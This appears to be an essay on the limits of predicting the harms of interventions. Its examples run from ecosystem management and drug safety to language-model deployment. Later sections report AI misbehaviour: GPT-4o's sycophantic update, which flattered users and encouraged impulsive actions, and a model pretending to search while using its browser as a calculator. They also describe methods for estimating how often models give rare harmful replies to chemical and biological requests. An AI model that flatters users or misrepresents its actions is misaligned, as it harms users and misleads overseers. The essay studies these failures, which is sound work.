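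Some questions about the whole system are easier to answer. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* finds that order-of-magnitude estimates are enough to predict fairly accurately whether a community will return to balance after a small disturbance. Like other forms of coarse-graining, such a forecast leaves out detail, so it would not help someone who needs to know what will happen to the seabirds.

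### Tests against real ecosystems

Most of these studies check predictions against outcomes generated by the model itself. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) compared a model's predictions with what happened after people introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish, to Gatun Lake in Panama. The model correctly predicted the direction of change for 9 of 12 groups of species. It wrongly predicted that black terns and some small fish would increase and that the blackbelt cichlid, another fish, would decrease.

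Coin flips would get at least nine right about 7% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill. The test also took place after the event, when ecologists already knew what the bass ate. Before a release, a forecaster has to work out which resident species the introduced one will affect, and the matrix for the existing community doesn't contain that information.

When modellers don't know how strongly species interact, they often use an ensemble, which is a set of plausible models. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* describes a way to generate one without long records of population counts, by requiring the ecosystem in each model to be stable and all its species to survive together. The forecasts are often inconclusive, which accurately reflects what the modellers know.

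More data may not make the models agree. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, fitted models to hundreds of microcosms, small laboratory ecosystems in which researchers had accounted for every species. Thousands of sets of interaction strengths fitted the data about equally well, but they implied different effects of the species on each other and did not reliably predict the results of interventions. Penalizing overfitting and using a more nonlinear model did not help.

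Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, reply that modellers have made accurate forecasts, though doing so is difficult. The microcosm study mainly tested Lotka–Volterra models, which are among the simplest for interacting species. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues accept that missing biology could explain the failures and that one study can't establish how common such failures are. Their result is still a reason not to treat a good fit to past data as evidence that a model can predict the effects of an intervention.

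A better test leaves one kind of intervention out of the data used to fit the model. *Linking individual bioenergetics to ecosystem dynamics with integral projection models* (2026) fitted a model of Yellowstone National Park to counts of elk, bison, wolves and cougars from the period when the predators were recovering, then used it to simulate the earlier loss of predators. In the simulation, vegetation and herbivores followed a different path during the recovery than during the decline. This is a harder test than matching the counts used to fit the model, but the modellers already knew how the real park had responded.

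### Four interventions and the warnings about them

*Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island.* On this Australian island near Antarctica, rabbits introduced in the 19th century stripped the vegetation. Managers began releasing the myxoma virus in 1978, and rabbit numbers fell from about 130,000 to under 20,000 in the 1980s. With fewer rabbits to eat, the island's cats ate more seabirds, so managers set out to eradicate the cats and killed the last one in 2000. By the mid-2000s, the island had more than 100,000 rabbits again. Dana Bergstrom and colleagues estimated in 2009 that vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island since 2000, and blamed the removal of the cats.

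John Dowding and colleagues disputed this in the same year. They argued that the virus had become less effective, and that rabbits had been just as numerous in the 1970s, when there were still plenty of cats. That is a strong objection to the idea that cats alone had controlled the rabbits. But cats may have been able to keep rabbit numbers down once the virus had reduced them. Because both controls weakened at about the same time, their effects are hard to separate using the island's history.

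The managers did know about the link. Diet studies in the 1970s had shown that rabbits were the cats' main food, and releases of the virus continued during the cat campaign. It is less clear whether anyone predicted the size of the rebound. The next programme targeted rabbits, rats and mice together. Its poison bait killed hundreds of native birds in 2010, so managers released a second rabbit virus before baiting again in 2011. This left fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. In 2014, the authorities declared the island free of all three pests, and its vegetation has been recovering.

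Between 1968 and 1975, Montana's fisheries managers put opossum shrimp into lakes upstream of Flathead Lake as food for kokanee salmon. A similar introduction in Kootenay Lake, in Canada, had seemed to produce larger salmon. The shrimp drifted down into Flathead Lake and ate the tiny animals that the salmon lived on. The salmon could hardly eat the shrimp, which spend the day in deep water and rise only at night, when salmon can't see them well. In Kootenay Lake, currents had carried shrimp up into shallow water, within reach of the salmon. The number of Flathead salmon spawning in the main creek fell from more than 100,000 in 1985 to about 50 in 1989, and the hundreds of bald eagles that had gathered there to eat them mostly stopped coming.

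In 1975, too late to inform the stocking of shrimp in Montana, researchers at Lake Tahoe reported that water fleas, an important food for fish, had nearly vanished after a similar introduction. But biologists had described the shrimp's daily migration before the Montana stocking began. A better reasoner might have combined that fact with the feeding habits of salmon and asked why Kootenay Lake was different.

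In 1935, sugar researchers brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, Australia, to control beetles that damage sugar cane, and released the toads' offspring. The toads did little to control the beetles. They now occupy more than a million square kilometres, and their poison kills native predators that try to eat them, including quolls (cat-sized marsupials) and large lizards.

Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit because it had no enemies, ate a broad diet and bred all year. His campaign led to a temporary ban on further releases, but the first toads were already in the wild, and the government lifted the ban in 1936. Froggatt was right about the danger but did not predict all the details. Later research has found that some native animals cope well with the toads, and some even benefit because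 the toads kill lizards that eat those animals' eggs.

*China's sparrow campaign.* In 1958, the Chinese government mobilised the public to kill sparrows because they ate grain. Scientists had objected beforehand. The zoologist Zheng Zuoxin had examined sparrows' stomachs and found that they also ate many insects, especially when raising young. The biologist Zhu Xi had described how a similar campaign in 18th-century Prussia led to insect plagues. The government took sparrows off its list of pests in 1960, during the Great Famine.

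In 2025, the economist Eyal Frank and colleagues estimated how much the campaign contributed to the famine by comparing counties according to how well their habitat suited sparrows. After the killing, a county whose suitability was one standard deviation higher had about a 5% larger fall in rice output and a 9% larger fall in wheat. They attribute nearly a fifth of the crop losses during the famine to the campaign, along with almost two million deaths. The state made the shortages deadlier by continuing to take grain from places where harvests had failed. These estimates depend on a model of where sparrows had lived, and on the assumption that counties better suited to sparrows didn't suffer more for some other reason. The government had ignored scientists who foresaw the mechanism.

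### The record of whole programmes

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often interventions cause harm. In 2016, Matthew Cock and colleagues counted 6,158 releases of insects to control insect pests. About a third led to established populations, and a tenth controlled the pest satisfactorily. David Suckling and René Sforza reported in 2014 that more than 99% of 512 species released against weeds had no known significant harmful effect on other plants.

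The harm that did occur was often predictable. In 2000, Robert Pemberton examined 117 established weed-control species in the United States and the Caribbean and found that 15 used native plants. Only one used a native plant that wasn't closely related to its target weed. Testing an insect on the target weed's relatives before release should therefore reveal most of the direct danger to plants.

Removing animals from islands also has a good record. In 2022, Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and found that 88% of the attempts had eliminated the unwanted animals. A 2016 review by Holly Jones and colleagues found that eradicating mammals had benefited 236 native species and harmed seven.

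These figures probably underestimate the harm, because indirect effects are harder to notice than a caterpillar feeding on the wrong plant, and many programmes did little monitoring. The rates also apply only to interventions similar to those already tried. Managers have removed rats from hundreds of islands and learned from the failures. A predictor planning to release a redesigned soil bacterium would have no comparable record to learn from.

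The record only partly supports the claim that causing very large effects requires a good model of the world. Two thirds of the insect releases failed to establish a population, so clumsy interventions often do have little lasting effect. But the sugar researchers transformed wildlife across much of Australia with about 100 toads, despite understanding the consequences poorly.

### What better data could fix

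Better measurements help most when planners know the links but not their strengths. If further fieldwork on the island of cats and rats narrowed the rats' effect to between 0.4 and 0.6, managers could be confident that removing cats would not harm seabirds. Aufderheide and colleagues found that the most valuable measurements are the death and predation rates of long-lived top predators that eat many kinds of prey, so planners don't need equally good data on everything.

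However, the community matrix describes small changes near the present balance, and removing every cat is a large change. The matrix's entries can also change after the intervention. Cane toads spread by about 10 km a year in the mid-20th century and later by more than 50, partly because the fastest toads bred with each other at the front and passed on their speed. Measurements of the first toads would not have shown this, so a predictor would have had to anticipate how the toads would evolve.

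Data on the existing ecosystem can't reveal a link that an intervention will create, but a small experiment sometimes can. Offering a cane toad to a captive quoll would have exposed the main danger of introducing the toads to Australia, which was that they poison native predators, but someone would have had to think of testing quolls. Some links also lie outside the usual food web, as when a drug given to cattle in South Asia killed vultures that ate the carcasses.

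A superhuman predictor might have foreseen the side effects at Flathead Lake using only the existing literature on shrimp and salmon. On Macquarie Island, better estimates of how many rabbits the cats and the virus were each killing could have improved the forecast. More data would probably not have saved the sparrows, since the government already had the evidence from their stomach contents.

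## Harms that appear only at large scale or after long accumulation

The makers of the refrigeration gas could release some over one field, watch the field for a year and correctly conclude that the gas did no harm there. They could still be wrong about what happens when the gas is everywhere. Some harms are too rare to turn up in a small test. Others arise only when many people, animals or machines affect each other or something they share, so testing individuals separately misses them. A harm can also build slowly towards a threshold, and the test may end long before the threshold is reached.

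### No cases in 3,000 patients

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure. If each person's true risk is $p$, a trial of $n$ people has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of containing no cases. The highest risk that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

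If none of the 3,000 people in a drug trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If ten million people then take the drug, up to about 10,000 of them could have liver failure.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but medical researchers were discussing it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Regulators now recommend it for side effects discovered only after a drug's launch. This can make such effects look more common than they are, because the rule gives an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a finding of no cases also depends on how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. A six-month trial, for example, puts no limit on the rate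 of a harm that begins in the second year.

A harm is much harder to detect if it is already common for other reasons. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1%. The drug again harms 1 person in 1,000, but a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The rule of three uses only the number of cases, but an intelligent predictor can also use other evidence. If a drug raised everyone's blood pressure by 2 millimetres of mercury, a trial with two groups of 1,500 would probably show it clearly. Doctors know how blood pressure affects the risk of stroke, so a predictor could estimate the number of extra strokes before any occurred. But a drug might harm only people with an unknown genetic trait and have no detectable effect on anyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 has the trait, a trial of 3,000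 people will probably include no one who has it, in which case no predictor could detect the danger from the results.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck began selling rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx in May 1999. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Each group had about 4,000 people, so there were roughly 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. If the drugs were equally safe, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 600 trials.

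The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents.

It was also plausible that rofecoxib would promote clots, because it blocks COX-2, an enzyme the body uses to make prostacyclin, which helps prevent them. In January 1999, Brendan McAdam, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that a similar drug reduced prostacyclin in volunteers without reducing thromboxane, which promotes clotting. A better reasoner could have combined this finding with the VIGOR results and concluded by 2000 that rofecoxib was probably dangerous.

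Reasoning alone would not have established how large the danger was. In a later trial, APPROVe, the extra heart attacks and strokes became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. The early trials also included few people with heart disease. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8% of older arthritis patients in Western Australia in 2000 were also taking medicines for heart disease or related conditions.

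Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) asked whether British medical records could have revealed the drug's cardiovascular harm earlier. They compared patients' use of the drug in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. With this method, the risk was clear after the drug had been on the market for two years. A second method, which compared these patients with similar ones who had stayed well, took three years.

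The two-year result is probably too optimistic. Use of a new drug grows over time, so patients are more likely to be taking it in later periods even if it is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which harm to look for. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a search through 100,000 harmless pairs of drugs and diseases would produce about 2,500 false alarms. A predictor that understood prostacyclin could also have reduced the delay by putting heart attacks near the top of the list for rofecoxib.

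More than 80 million people took rofecoxib (Vioxx). The APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues extrapolate to a possible 1.3 million worldwide. The extrapolation assumes that the average user faced the same added risk as people in a long trial, so it may be much too high. For the United States, *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the U.S. deaths at about 10,000.

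Some of this harm was foreseen but ignored. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the US Food and Drug Administration to demand further safety trials, but that the agency required only warnings on the label.

### A painkiller for cattle

A cattle trial of diclofenac would not include vultures, the animals the drug killed in South Asia. The drug came into wide use on Indian livestock after a patent expired. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure, and their numbers fell by as much as 95–99% in the 1990s, according to Stanford Health Policy's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*.

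Very few carcasses had to contain a lethal dose. Rhys Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that between 1 in 760 and 1 in 130 would be enough to explain the decline. Suppose the figure is 1 in 200 and each vulture feeds every three days, or about 122 times a year. Its chance of surviving the year is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{122} \approx 0.54$$

if nothing else kills it. At that rate, about 95% of the original birds would be dead within five years, and vultures lay only one egg a year. Yet a survey of 100 carcasses would probably not have found a single lethal one.

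*The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates that the loss of the vultures raised human death rates by more than 4%, because carcasses they would have eaten were left to rot. A summary with the same title from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago adds that affected districts had more dogs and dirtier water, and that sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply. The Week's *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million* puts the toll at about 104,386 extra deaths a year, or half a million in total. These estimates come from comparing districts that suited vultures with others. They could be wrong if death rates in the two kinds of district diverged for another reason, but the evidence on dogs, vaccines and water makes the link to vultures more credible.

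A predictor could have foreseen part of this from the common knowledge that vultures ate dead cattle. Giving the drug to a few vultures of the affected Asian species would then have shown that it was poisonous to them. A test on another species might have missed the danger, because Barnett Rattner and colleagues reported in 2008 that American turkey vultures tolerated more than 100 times the dose estimated to kill half of the Asian vultures given it. Knowing that vultures would eat the drug was therefore not enough to predict that it would kill the Asian species.

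### Lead that stays in the bones

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and in 1924 five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed.

A government committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It acknowledged that much wider use might create hazards it had not seen, and recommended further study.

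The committee was looking too early. When people take in a steady amount of a substance that leaves the body slowly, the amount in their bodies after $t$ years, as a share of its eventual level, is

$$1 - 2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is the half-life. For lead in bone, $H$ is roughly 20 years, so three years of exposure produces only about 10% of the eventual level. CFCs similarly built up in the air for decades before anyone noticed the damage.

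A predictor that knew the half-life could have calculated this build-up in 1925. Working out how little lead can harm a child's brain would have been much harder, because the effect is too subtle to notice in one child. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth had lower average intelligence scores, even though none had obvious symptoms. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, mainly because of leaded petrol. Henderson had foreseen slow, widespread poisoning, and governments allowed the fuel anyway, but the full extent of the harm became clear only after decades of exposure.

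### Forecasting a language model's rare failures

Developers of language models have the same problem as drug companies, because they test a model on thousands of questions and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. The method measures how close each question comes to causing a failure, much as a blood pressure reading can reveal a danger before anyone has a stroke.

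A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate $p$ for every question in the test.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is, and fit a straight line.
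4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

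For example, suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives the first two rows of this table. The value of $-\ln p$ halves with each tenfold increase in rarity, so extending this pattern gives the other two rows.

| Rarity of the question | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

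Asking 1,000 questions once each would probably produce no harmful replies, but asking 100,000 would almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

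The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so the 28% that fell outside the tenfold range must typically have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the forecasts differed from the truth by less than two percentage points on average.

The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extremes. Attackers who adapt to the model and people who find new uses for it break the first assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of conversations. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many more samples.

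Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful replies, and give each one a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{chance that the original model gives this reply}}{\text{chance that the altered model gives it}}$$

Averaging the weights, with harmless replies counted as zero, gives the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers often lack.

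Angell and colleagues found that testing a model with one reply per question can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. From a sample of reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the rest. But they divided the rewordings at random, so many of the "unseen" requests were variants of ones already in the sample.

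In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no access to the model's inner workings. They search for the worst replies in stages, each time generating new prompts similar to those that produced the worst replies before. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents about 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts. As few as 200 queries can be enough to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. However, the prompts come from a mathematical recipe, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of failure rates in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes another approach, which trains the model itself so that extreme-value forecasts of its failures become more accurate.

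### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour was common enough for users to notice within days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

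OpenAI thinks the model's flattery resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's update did well in the usual pre-release checks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user results. It later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, so the release was partly a failure to act on a warning.

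A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often enjoy flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A better predictor could have worked out that rewarding approval would encourage flattery, but it would have found it harder to predict how months of flattery would affect someone who relied on the chatbot for personal advice, a use that OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier.

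OpenAI has since developed a more realistic test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply and have the new model write a new one. Automatic graders count various kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compare the rates with those after release. Across several models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

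For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better where rates changed substantially. The simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect they can reduce.

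Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that old conversations may not show what a model will do with new abilities.

The simulation tests one reply at a time, so it can't show how a person changes after months of these replies, or what happens when many AI systems adapt to one another. In early experiments, simulating longer conversations did not noticeably improve the predictions, but those predictions were about how often the model misbehaves, not how its behaviour affects people over time.

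## Whether a predictor can tell when it is outside its competence

A predictor that misses a danger could still avoid the disaster if it could tell that its forecast was unreliable and asked for more tests. But a predictor usually calculates its uncertainty with the same model that may be wrong.

### Ten thousand measurements of the wrong thing

Suppose chemists measure how fast the refrigeration gas breaks down. They work in clean air, where the rate averages 5.0 in some convenient unit. In real air, which contains dust, it is 5.1. Single measurements scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error, which is the typical error that scatter alone leaves in the average of $n$ measurements, is

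$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10,000 measurements the standard error is 0.01, and the chemists report a 95% interval of roughly 4.98 to 5.02. The true value is ten standard errors from the centre of that interval.

| Measurements | Standard error | Bias, in standard errors | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 11% |
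| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | Practically none |

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the chemists more certain but less likely to be right. Measurements in dusty air would expose the error, but the chemists would need a reason to take them.

Bayesian reasoning can also misstate its own uncertainty. When every version of a model is wrong, updating on more data settles on the version closest to the truth, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020). The true error rate of the resulting intervals can then be arbitrarily far from the stated one. In a simulation in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models* (2021), intervals that should have contained their target 90% of the time did so only 80% of the time with a wrong model and 1,000 observations, compared with around 90% with the right model. These rates are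 rough because they come from only 100 repetitions. The target was also only the best value that the wrong model allowed, which may be far from the truth.

### Fifty models that agree

Comparing several models seems a natural safeguard, but it works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, typically of size 3, and a part of its own, typically of size 1. The shared part moves every forecast by the same amount, so the forecasts differ from each other only by about 1. The typical error of the average of $m$ models is

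$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{1^2}{m}}$$

For fifty models this is just over 3. Anyone who treats the spread as the uncertainty will expect an error of about 1, and adding more models of the same kind won't correct that.

Models tend to make the same errors when they are trained on the same data or omit the same process. Learned weather models, for instance, often made errors on the same record-breaking events. Similarly, if fifty chemistry models all omitted a gas's reaction on dust, they would all predict that the gas has no effect on soil.

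### How the usual alarms work

Machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to warn that a model is outside its training. One of them measures distance:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record their features, the numbers that the network uses internally to describe each example.
2. Calculate the features' average, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together.
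3. For a new example with features $z$, calculate the distance
$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$
4. Raise the alarm if $d$ is larger than it is for 95% of familiar examples.

With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. The method assumes that unfamiliar examples differ from familiar ones in features the network has learned. A related method fits a probability distribution to the training examples and flags any new example that is improbable under that distribution.

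Ensemble disagreement is a simpler way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Developers train several models from different random starting points, give them all the same input, and flag it as unfamiliar if their answers differ widely. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs make the models disagree, so it misses those on which the models all make the same error.

Conformal prediction doesn't try to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It uses past errors to put a margin around each forecast:

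1. Keep 99 past cases out of the training data.
2. Forecast each of them and record the size of the error.
3. Find the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.
4. Add and subtract that amount from every new forecast.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the error has a 95% chance of falling within the margin. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model gets wider margins.

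But the 95% is an average over all cases. If 4% of cases are unusual, the margin could be wrong for all of them and right for 99% of the rest, and it would still be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the new case comes from a different source, as a gas with no precedent does.

### When detection is possible at all

There are mathematical limits on any predictor's ability to detect when it is outside its competence. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied a learner that sees only familiar examples and must produce a rule for separating them from unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable for a collection of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every one of those situations.

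No algorithm can tell when it is outside its competence if it must handle every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose a tenth of familiar refrigerants contain bromine. In one possible future, none of the dangerous new refrigerants contain it, and in another, all of them do. The best rule accepts refrigerants with bromine in the first future but rejects them in the second if dangerous new ones are common. The training data are the same in both futures, so the algorithm can't determine which rule to use.

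Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also be unlearnable when the two groups don't overlap. They find favourable cases, such as images whose subject and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, but conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are.

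Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. If a gap of at least some known size separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, a learner can accept only inputs within that distance of a known example. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones. Real data may often have properties like this, which would explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. But they also prove that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, a learner can't always learn to tell the two groups apart, even when they don't overlap.

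### An airplane among cats and dogs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the detection methods themselves. A network that has learned only to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. The network's confidence measures how clearly the image favours one label over the other, not whether the image belongs to either group.

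Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method gave a random dog a higher strangeness score than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models with alarms based on the models' confidence. When the alarms were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

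Learning more about familiar data can even make a predictor worse at detecting unfamiliar data. As an ensemble or a Bayesian model receives more familiar examples, its uncertainty about its parameters shrinks everywhere, including where it has no examples. Detectors that flag values with low probability density have a similar problem. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns a random unfamiliar value a lower density than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, does so 92% of the time, because its density keeps falling to the right. But nobody could choose that model without knowing where the unfamiliar values would be.

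Training a predictor on examples from outside its known categories helps it reject unfamiliar inputs only if the examples resemble those inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of neither. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

This criticism is convincing for networks that can only choose from a fixed set of labels. It applies less to a general reasoner, which can consider directly whether an airplane is a kind of dog. Li and colleagues themselves find that larger models with broader training detect unfamiliar images better, although even the largest one they tested made errors that no distance method could remove.

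### Language models on their own reliability

Language models are the most general reasoners available for testing, and people can ask them how sure they are. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more text, from a system that has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. This objection is a reason to check the replies, but the replies could still be informative.

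In tests from 2025, language models often answered questions when they should have declined. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. Extra reasoning training made the models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a difficult test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had identified a problem as unsolvable even when they went on to answer it, which hints that the failure lies partly in what the models report.

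Newer models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them how likely each of their answers was to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the score of about 0.19 they would have got by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

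Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models generally lowered their confidence on these to 25%, the level of a pure guess. They generally recognised that they didn't know the answer, but this was easy because the questions themselves made it obvious that the models lacked the information.

Research problems are a harder test, because they may look solvable until someone tries. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

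| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

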